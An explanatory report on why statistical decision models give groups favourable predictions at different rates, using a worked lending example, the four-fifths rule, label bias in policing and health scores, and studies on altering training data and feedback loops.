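# Why models give groups favourable predictions at different rates, and whether changing the training data can stop it

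## What does it mean for a model to give groups favourable predictions at different rates?

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A developer builds such a model from records of past cases. Each record contains features of a person, such as income or years of experience, and a label. The label is the outcome recorded for that case, for example whether the borrower repaid the loan or the applicant got the job. The model captures the statistical link between features and labels, and uses it to predict the labels of people whose outcomes are not yet known.

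Models often give favourable predictions to one group at a higher rate than to another, such as to men than to women, or to white applicants than to Black applicants. Because this pattern comes from the training data, researchers in algorithmic fairness have devised many ways of changing the data to remove it. These methods raise three separate questions: whether a developer can remove the difference, whether it stays removed once the model is in use, and whether removing it corrects an error or creates one. The answers depend on which difference is meant, and several of the quantities involved have confusingly similar names.

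### Rates in the data and rates in the predictions

The favourable outcome is the result a person wants from the decision, such as approval, an interview or, where a model is used to detect benefit fraud, not being selected for investigation. Most software calls whatever the model is built to detect the "positive" class, so a positive prediction from a fraud model is unfavourable. Here, positive always means favourable. A false positive is then a person with an unfavourable label who gets the favourable prediction, such as a borrower who gets the loan and does not repay.

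A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label in the data is favourable. Its selection rate is the share of its members for whom the model predicts the favourable outcome. The selection gap is one group's selection rate minus another's, which papers and software also call the statistical parity difference or the demographic parity difference. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Demographic parity means that all groups have the same selection rate, so the gap is 0 and every impact ratio is 1.

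Writers use "base rate" for both the share of favourable labels in the data and the share of favourable predictions, so a reader can blame the model for a difference that was already in the records. From here on, this report uses the term only for labels. Software can cause the same confusion. The *statistical_parity_difference* function in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, returns the difference in selection rates if the user supplies predictions, but the difference in base rates if the user supplies only labels. It also subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other group's, so the result is usually negative. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn toolkit, instead defines the measure as the absolute difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

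The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same model. Selection rates of 4% and 2% give a gap of 2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.5. Rates of 98% and 96% give the same gap but a ratio of 0.98. That ratio sounds harmless, but the model refuses one group twice as often as the other, so a ratio means little without the rates used to calculate it.

### Two hundred loan applicants

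Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, compared with 30 in group B. The lender cannot see which applicants would repay, but it can see one yes/no feature. In both groups, 80% of those who would repay have the feature, as do 20% of those who would not. The model approves every applicant who has the feature.

| | Group A | Group B |
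|---|---|---|
| Good repayers (base rate) | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Good repayers with the feature | 48 | 24 |
| Bad repayers with the feature | 8 | 14 |
| Approvals (selection rate) | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 86% | 63% |

The selection gap is 18 points, and the impact ratio of group B is 38/56, or 0.68. Yet the model is group-blind, meaning that it does not receive group membership as an input, and it applies the same rule to all 200 people.

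The lender's model treats the groups identically by a common standard called equalised odds, which requires the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to be the same in all groups. The TPR is the share of people with a favourable label who get the favourable prediction, and the FPR is the share of people with an unfavourable label who get it. The model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each group. A good repayer therefore has the same chance of a loan in group B as in group A, and the model is right about 80 applicants out of 100 in either group. The model also meets a weaker version of the standard, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

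For the lender, the model's approvals are more reliable in group A and its refusals are more reliable in group B. Of the 56 people in group A who get loans, 48 repay (86%), compared with 24 of the 38 in group B (63%). Refusals are correct for 73% of the people turned down in A and 90% of those turned down in B. When error rates are equal across groups but base rates differ, only a perfect model could avoid both differences.

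Many models first produce a score, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. The scores are calibrated within groups if, in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% have the favourable label, and likewise for other scores. If the lender's model gives everyone with the feature the same score, the natural choice is 77%, because 72 of the 94 applicants with the feature repay. That is too low for group A, where 86% of them repay, and too high for group B, where 63% do, so the scores are not calibrated within the groups.

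A group-aware model, which receives group membership as an input, could fix this. It would give applicants with the feature scores of 86% in A and 63% in B, and applicants without it 27% and 10%. These scores are calibrated in both groups. But if the lender approves everyone above 50%, the same 94 people get loans and the gap is still 18 points. Scores can therefore be calibrated and still leave a large selection gap. The online teaching chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* also gives a version of calibration for models that output only yes or no, which requires approvals to be correct equally often in every group, and likewise refusals. The lender's decisions fail this test whether or not the model receives group membership.

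### Why the gap follows the base rates

The 18 points are no accident of the numbers. Every approval goes either to someone with a favourable label or to someone without one. The first kind of person makes up a share of the group equal to its base rate, and the model approves a fraction TPR of them. Everyone else makes up the remainder, and the model approves a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two contributions gives

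selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

For group A this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The identity holds for any yes/no model and any group, because it only counts people. If the two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one line from the other leaves

selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates),

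which here is 0.6 × 30 points, or 18.

The term TPR − FPR measures how well the model separates good repayers from bad ones. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap therefore grows as the model gets better. A perfect model would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B, a gap of 30 points and an impact ratio of 0.5. *Group Fairness Metrics* states that, as a direct consequence of the definitions, a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity if base rates differ. A lender who replaced the feature with a weaker one, present in 60% of good repayers and 40% of bad ones, would approve 52 people in A and 46 in B. The gap would shrink to 6 points, but only because the model had become worse at identifying good repayers.

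A gap can also arise when base rates are equal. Suppose both groups had a base rate of 45% and an FPR of 20%, but the model recognised 80% of the good repayers in A and only 60% of those in B. The identity then gives a gap of 9 points, all of it because the model misses more of the good repayers in B. A lender can't identify the cause of a gap from selection rates alone, so someone has to check the labels and the error rates too. Equalised odds is only as reliable as the labels, and Fairlearn explicitly states the assumption that the recorded target must be a sound measurement of the thing that matters.

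Demographic parity does not use the labels, which is both its attraction and its weakness. People who want equal selection rates tend to hold one of two views that Fairlearn describes: that the data misrepresent the world, for instance because an employer has been turning away qualified women, or that the data accurately record an unjust state of affairs. If neither is true, according to Fairlearn, the measure may not be useful for judging fairness. Demographic parity also doesn't constrain who is selected within each group. Fairlearn quotes an example from the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The lender could do the same by approving the 56 people in A who have the feature and choosing 56 people in B at random. Selection rates would match, but 48 of the loans in A would go to good repayers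 and only about 17 of those in B. Group B would then have a worse repayment record than careful lending would have given it.

Conditional demographic parity is a middle position that requires equal selection rates only among people who share some characteristic that legitimately bears on the decision. The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men who applied were more likely to get in than women, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. According to Fairlearn, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women. Statisticians call this reversal between the overall and departmental results Simpson's paradox.

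Under the conditional test, the lender's 18-point gap disappears. In both groups, the model approves every applicant with the feature and no applicant without it. Whether the model is fair then depends on whether the feature is a fair basis for granting a loan, which we can't determine by counting approvals.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a selection gap comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted it as covering practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Employers and agencies then needed a way to judge how large a difference had to be to matter. In 1978, four federal agencies, including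 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), provided one in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

Under the Guidelines, codified in EEOC (2024), the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group. This threshold is an impact ratio of 0.8. If the lender were an employer, its ratio of 0.68 would fall short, and it would have to select 45 people from group B instead of 38 to reach the threshold. The weaker feature described earlier would pass, with a ratio of 46/52, or 0.88, so an employer can satisfy the rule by using a weaker feature to select people.

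The same passage of the Guidelines says that smaller differences may still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. Larger differences may not count if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, show that the four-fifths rule was a rule of thumb for setting the agencies' enforcement priorities, and that courts treat a ratio below 0.8 as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

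Courts have generally preferred a significance test, such as the chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test. For the lender, Fisher's test works out how often the two groups would end up at least 18 approvals apart if the 94 approvals were dealt out at random among the 200 applicants, ignoring group. This would happen less than 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. Courts look for a figure below some conventional cutoff, such as 10%, 5% or 1%.

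Raghavan and Kim show that the impact ratio can't tell us whether a difference in hiring rates is due to chance. In their example, two firms each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex. The other had 10 of each, and hired three men and two women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Even the large firm's difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% cutoff, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in seven.

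When samples are small, large gaps between groups often arise by chance. If an employer tossed a fair coin for each of ten applicants per group, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in 56% of cases, even though both groups had the same chance of selection. With 100 applicants per group, it would still happen in about 12% of cases. The lender's gap of 18 points has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. Splitting the data into smaller subgroups makes the rates even less reliable. In a synthetic hiring data set in *Group Fairness Metrics*, the model selects five of the 22 non-binary applicants with the top test score, a rate of 23%. Selecting one more would raise the rate to 27%. Comparing more subgroups also makes it more likely that one of them will fail by chance.

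In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 50,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly by any of the usual cutoffs, though the impact ratio is 0.98. Some courts therefore also ask whether a difference is big enough to matter in practice.

Either way, the statistics are only the first step in a case. If the plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparate impact. Developers have nonetheless taken the 0.8 threshold out of this setting and used it as a general pass mark for models. For example, the hiring-software company pymetrics tested its models against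 it before release. Fairlearn's documentation says that outside US federal employment law the rule "has no validity" and that passing it can give an unjustified sense of legal safety.

The federal government is retreating from disparate-impact liability, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule, but has not abolished it. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, aims to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, in December 2025, and the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality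 of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional. It objects mainly that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued, and it argues that unequal effects should count only where they point to likely intent. The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive provisions, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the four-fifths rule as EEOC guidance but leave the statute unchanged,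 so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims over a hiring model.

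## Where do the differences come from?

A selection gap can come from the training data, the model, or both, and neither the four-fifths rule nor a significance test can explain it. Favourable labels may be rarer in one group because its circumstances are worse, because someone recorded its outcomes wrongly, or because the developer chose to predict a rough proxy for what matters. Earlier decisions may also have determined whose outcomes were recorded. The cutoff between favourable and unfavourable labels can fall where the groups differ most, and a model in use can alter the data used to train its successor. The model can then enlarge any difference in the data. These causes often occur together, and the records alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

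### Unequal circumstances

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, trained a standard model on 2018 US Census data to predict which workers earned more than $50,000. The model was right about 82% of the time. It predicted a high income for White people more often than for Black people, by 17.7 percentage points. A gap follows from the base rates even if nobody made a mistake, because a larger share of White workers earned that much, as in the lending example.

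More data of the same kind doesn't help much. Ding and colleagues compared a 1994 survey of about 50,000 people with the 2018 data, covering about 1.6 million. The share of high earners whom the model correctly identified rose from 58.0% to 66.5% among White people, but only from 46.5% to 51.7% among Black people, so the gap in true positive rates grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, since $50,000 was worth much less in 2018. But size alone can't solve the problem, because age, education and occupation don't fully determine income. Even the best possible model therefore makes errors, and with unequal base rates some difference between the groups will remain.

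An accurate label can still record an injustice. If employers underpay Black workers, the survey correctly shows their low pay, and the employers are at fault. Changing those labels to "high income" would make the records false, though a developer might still want equal selection rates for other reasons.

### Errors in the labels

With label bias, the records themselves are wrong, and more so for one group than another. Measuring it requires a second source of information about the same outcome, which is rarely available. To get one for drug crime in Oakland, California, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. They compared these estimates with the police department's drug arrests in 2010.

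Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in the areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it would have directed patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. Estimated drug use was roughly the same in both groups.

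The comparison depends on the accuracy of the estimates. National patterns may not hold in Oakland, people may hide drug use from a survey, and they may buy or use drugs away from home. Lum and Isaac reply that people have far more reason to hide drug use from the police than from health researchers. In their *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, they add that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which makes a person's home a reasonable guess at the location. Even large errors in the estimates could leave most of a 200-fold difference unexplained.

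Whether the Oakland labels are wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure, because they may record arrests accurately while giving a badly skewed picture of drug crime.

### Predicting a substitute outcome

Developers often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they predict something easier to measure. The best-documented case is a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex conditions extra attention from nurses and doctors. A high score is the favourable outcome here. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

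The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year. It did not receive race as an input, and it predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital flagged patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

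Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on who got flagged. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures are percentages of the flagged patients, not of all Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so if the hospital flagged 3% of all patients, it flagged roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients before any correction. Because the hospital was already flagging Black patients at a higher rate, demographic parity would have reduced the number of Black patients flagged, even though they were getting too few places for their level of illness.

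The simulation also relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a model can't know in advance. A more practical test was to retrain the model with a different label. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new model on total costs, 14.1% of the patients it ranked in the top 3% were Black. Training on avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, raised the share to 21.0%, and training on the number of active chronic conditions raised it to 26.7%. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting costs. Its top 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But they also accounted for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%, and this measure is closer to the programme's purpose.

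The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Doctors made the final choice of whom to enrol, but they had corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

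Writers commonly call this label bias too, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* does, but it needs a different remedy. Checking the cost records for errors would not have fixed the hospital's model, because the costs were correct.

### Missing outcomes and missing people

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them. Similarly, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that nobody can observe whether a prisoner would reoffend without releasing them. Such records have selective labels, and the people in them may differ from the people the model will have to make decisions about.

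The earlier lending example shows how misleading they can be. Suppose that in the past the lender's staff approved everyone in group A who had the feature, but also required a guarantor from applicants in group B. Of the 38 people in B with the feature, 12 who would repay and two who would not could provide one. The lender's records would then show 48 of 56 borrowers repaying in A and 12 of 14 in B. That is 86% in both groups, so the staff's harsher treatment of group B would have hidden the fact that 60% of all applicants in A would repay and only 30% of those in B.

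Selective labels can also create a difference. If an agency treats everyone it never investigated as honest, the group it investigates most will tend to look least honest. An agency that uses only completed investigations, as Amsterdam did when it trained a welfare-fraud model, avoids that assumption but still lacks outcomes for everyone else.

Skewed sampling is a related problem, in which one group is rare in the training data or missing from it. The model then mostly fits the larger group, which harms the smaller group only if the link between features and labels differs between the two. In the original lending example, the feature identifies good repayers equally well in both groups, so a lender with records only from group A would arrive at the same rule. In image recognition, however, skewed sampling can do harm. Ding and colleagues recount how, after researchers showed that commercial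 face-analysis systems did badly on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold drop in errors for them.

### Deleting people compared with changing their labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much skewed sampling and label bias matter by deliberately introducing each into data. They used seven data sets: five tables of records about people or communities, one collection of chest X-rays and one of skin images. One table, Adult, comes from the 1994 income survey and is the most common test case in fairness research. They used it twice, once to compare men with women and once to compare married with unmarried people.

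They first set aside part of each data set for testing and left it unaltered. They then altered the rest, either by deleting some or all of the disadvantaged group or by changing a share of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and used it to train and tune the models. They repeated each experiment ten times. None of the models for the tabular data received group membership as an input.

The table gives the average gaps in percentage points, from logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

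| Data and groups | True positive gap: unaltered | Group deleted | 20% of labels flipped | Selection gap: unaltered | Group deleted | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Adult, married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 37 | 36 | 38 |
| Compas (reoffending), White and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 28 |
| Crime (communities), by ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
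| Folktables (employment), White and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| German credit, over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Skin images, lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 9 | 17 |

Deleting the disadvantaged group usually had little effect on the true positive gap. The gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, those between men and women in Adult and in the chest X-rays, and it shrank for unmarried people. Even in Adult, the gap stayed almost unchanged at 9 points when 80% of the women were deleted, and rose to 21 points only when all of them were.

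Flipping labels did more harm. Flipping 20% of women's favourable labels raised the gap in true positive rates on the Adult dataset from 8 to 21 percentage points, and flipping all of them raised it to 55.

The same 20% of flips raised the selection gap in Adult only from 18 to 20 points. This follows from the identity in the lending example, because only 11% of women in the data earned more than $50,000. The flips reduced the model's true positive rate for women from 53% to 40%, but a 13-point loss among 11% of women lowers their selection rate by only about 1.5 points. A developer who tracked only the selection gap would hardly notice that the model now missed a quarter of the high-earning women it used to identify.

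Label bias had a larger effect on the gap when other features were strong proxies for group membership. To measure proxy strength, Ceccon and colleagues trained another model to infer group membership from the other features. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.998 in the chest X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in Compas and 0.68 in Folktables. Strong proxies let a model apply the lowered labels to the disadvantaged group alone, instead of spreading the errors to everyone. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from Adult one by one, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap.

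The results on Compas are an extreme example of the errors spreading. When all the favourable labels of Black defendants were changed to unfavourable, logistic regression gave the favourable prediction to 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%. For White defendants, whose labels were unchanged, the rate fell from 85% to 22%. The selection gap shrank from 26 to 12 points. A support vector classifier gave almost nobody the favourable prediction, and its gap was zero. A selection gap of zero can therefore come from labels so bad that the model is useless.

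Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two treatments. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, deleting the disadvantaged group gave a smaller true positive gap than keeping it. The improvement clearly exceeded the variation between runs only for unmarried people in Adult, where it was 13 points. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating this as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend using scarce records from disadvantaged groups for testing first.

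The test data were random samples of the original records, so they kept any label bias in those records. The researchers also deleted people and flipped labels at random, whereas real omissions and errors may be concentrated among particular members of a group, such as the poorest. Despite these limits, the comparison is strong evidence that adding more records from a group is a poor first response if the group's labels are unreliable.

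### Where the label's cut-off falls

Many favourable labels begin as numbers, such as an income or a test score, and someone has to decide where the favourable range starts. In the Adult dataset, the favourable label means an income above $50,000. Ding and colleagues show that this is a rather odd threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so few people in either group had the favourable label.

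One consequence is that models look unusually accurate for Black people and women in Adult. Logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Few women in the dataset have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

To find out how much the cut-off mattered, Ding and colleagues traced the data back to the original survey, recovered the actual incomes and trained new models with cut-offs from $6,000 to about $70,000. The selection gap and the true positive gap both varied substantially with the cut-off. *FETA* (2022), a paper on training fair neural networks, takes these results to show that unfairness is most severe at around $30,000, and uses that cut-off for its own tests. Ding and colleagues also found that enforcing demographic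 parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so hundreds of papers may have tested their methods at a cut-off where the problem was relatively easy.

The cut-off has this effect because almost everyone earns more than a very low amount and almost nobody earns more than a very high one, so the gap between the groups' rates can be largest somewhere in between. Suppose that two groups' incomes follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off halfway between the two averages gives base rates of 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. A cut-off two standard deviations above the richer group's average gives 2.3% and 0.6%, a gap of less than 2 points. But the ratio of the poorer group's rate to the richer group's is less equal at the higher cut-off, at 0.27 instead of 0.67. A developer could therefore make the difference look better or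 worse, with no change in anyone's income, by choosing both the cut-off and the measure.

### Decisions that shape later data

A model's decisions can determine what goes into its next set of training data. Lum and Isaac simulated this for Oakland by assuming that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added the extra crimes to the records and ran the algorithm again for the next day. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. According to HRDAG's FAQ, the same would happen even if the original records were perfectly representative, because the patrols would soon make them unrepresentative.

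Ensign and colleagues worked out the mathematics with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day, the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is the police's running estimate of where crime happens.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random split between them, which need not be half and half. The odds of each split depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. The police can never discover that the crime rates are the same, because they gather so little information about the area they seldom visit.

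Even a small difference in crime rates leads to a runaway result. Suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. The probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

(B's share of balls × 0.11) / (A's share × 0.10 + B's share × 0.11).

B's chance of gaining the next ball is 52% if it has half the balls, and 62% if it has 60% of them. The chance is always higher than B's current share, so the share tends to keep growing. In the long run, B receives all the patrols, although only about 52% of the crime happens there.

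Ensign and colleagues also ran their urn model with data from Oakland, using the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them. When crimes reported by residents counted as much as those discovered by patrols, the error was smaller but did not disappear.

They found a remedy that changes only the data. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the police discard 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, A and B then contribute equal shares of their incidents, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9. With this rule, the urn settled on the correct shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. The rule assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers make arrests more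 readily in one area, the remedy will preserve that bias.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a field experiment reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed arrests in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which. The racial make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Inside the marked areas, arrests were about twice as high with the algorithm's maps, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

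This result is reassuring about one kind of system, but it doesn't refute the simulations. The Los Angeles algorithm mainly used burglaries and car thefts, which victims tend to report regardless of where police patrol, rather than drug arrests. The analysts' maps may also have had the same biases as the algorithm's. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so the trial could not compare a place that had followed the algorithm for years with one that had not. Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol.

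### What the model adds

The model can enlarge a difference even when every label is correct. Suppose the lender knows nothing about its 200 applicants except their group. The best available score for each applicant is then their group's base rate, 60% in A and 30% in B, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, it approves all of A and none of B, which turns a 30-point difference in the labels into a 100-point gap in approval rates.

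No other rule would be more accurate with so little information. The lender is right about 60 people in A and 70 in B, or 65% overall. If it instead approved 60% of A and 30% of B at random, its selection rates would match the base rates, but it would be right only 55% of the time. The yes/no decision treats scores of 51% and 99% the same, so small differences near the cut-off become large ones.

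Better information usually reduces this effect, but the gap still depends on the cut-off. The earlier group-aware model, with scores of 86% or 27% in A and 63% or 10% in B, produced a gap of 18 points at a cut-off of 50%. With the same scores and a cut-off of 70%, the lender approves 56 people in A and nobody in B. At 20%, it approves everyone in A and 38 people in B, a gap of 62 points.

When Ceccon and colleagues trained models on unaltered data, the models enlarged some differences between groups and reduced others. In Compas, White defendants had the favourable label 13 points more often than Black defendants, but the model predicted it 26 points more often. In Crime, the difference grew from 55 points to 62, while in the German credit data it shrank from 15 to 6. As in the lending example, the reason may be where the base rates fall relative to the 50% cut-off. The base rates in Compas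 were 61% and 48%, on either side of the cut-off, as were those in Crime. In the German data both were above it, at 73% and 58%, so a model with weak information would approve most people in each group. The cut-off can't be the full explanation, because in the skin images both base rates were well below 50% and the difference still grew, from 9 points to 15.

Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions differ more between groups than its training data do. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term to 2017 work by Zhao and colleagues on recognising activities in images. A model with no bias amplification can still reproduce an unfair difference in its training data in full.

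Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, show that the original measure of bias amplification didn't account for how common each group was and combined two effects. A model might predict cooking more often because the person in a picture is a woman, or predict a woman more often because the person is cooking. Their own measure separates these effects, only the first of which concerns how a group's members fare in the predictions.

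*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) investigated the causes with a simple image-classification task in which the researchers could control the bias precisely. The strength of amplification was correlated with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data, and it could vary greatly during training. Two developers with the same data could therefore end up with different gaps. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict. The lender that knows only its applicants' groups is the extreme case. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) adds a mathematical theory of how strongly models amplify differences, and its experiments support the theory's predictions.

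## Can the data show whether a difference is an error?

Lum and Isaac could question Oakland's arrest records because they had a health survey to compare them with, but most developers have only the records. Suppose the lender has a label for each of its 200 applicants, and 60 labels are favourable in group A but only 30 in group B. Group B may repay half as often as group A. Or the two groups may repay equally often, but the lender's staff recorded half of B's good repayers as defaulters, perhaps by treating their late payments more harshly.

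### One set of records, two explanations

The table compares the two explanations for group B, assuming that the labels in group A are correct. The model is the same as before and approves everyone who has the yes/no feature. In the second column, six of the 30 mislabelled people have the feature.

| Group B | Labels accurate | Half of good repayers mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable labels | 30 | 30 |
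| Unfavourable labels | 70 | 70 |
| People who would repay | 30 | 60 |
| Good repayers approved | 24 (80%) | 30 (50%) |
| Bad repayers approved | 14 (20%) | 8 (20%) |

The lender's files are identical in both cases. In each group, the model approves 80% of people with favourable labels and 20% of the others, so it appears to satisfy equalised odds. If the labels are wrong, however, the model rejects half of B's good repayers but only a fifth of A's.

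The problem is one of arithmetic. For any group,

recorded base rate = true rate × (1 − missed share) + (1 − true rate) × wrongly credited share,

where the missed share is the fraction of good repayers with an unfavourable label, and the wrongly credited share is the fraction of bad repayers with a favourable one. The lender knows only the left-hand side. A recorded rate of 30% fits a true rate of 30% with no errors, or 60% with half of the good repayers missed. It also fits a true rate of 20% if one bad repayer in eight got a favourable label, in which case the records flatter group B. A million more applicants would pin down the 30% more precisely and leave the three unknowns as they were. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

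Features help only if the lender knows something about them that isn't in the records. If the lender knew that repayers in A and B were equally likely to have the feature, and that non-repayers were too, it could rule out equal repayment. With equal repayment, 56 people in B would have the feature, as in A, but only 38 do. However, the feature might be a steady job or a long credit history, which good repayers in B may have had less chance to acquire.

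### Two assumptions about the labels

The records can't show whether a gap is an error, so anyone who says that it is, or that it isn't, relies on an assumption. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named the two most common assumptions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities a decision should ideally be based on, such as an applicant's potential, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as a test score.

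The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the measurements are close to the truth. The "we're all equal" assumption is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities, even if their measurements differ. Both can be false, because one is about measurement and the other is about people. For example, group B might have a true repayment rate of 45% and also have a third of its good repayers mislabelled.

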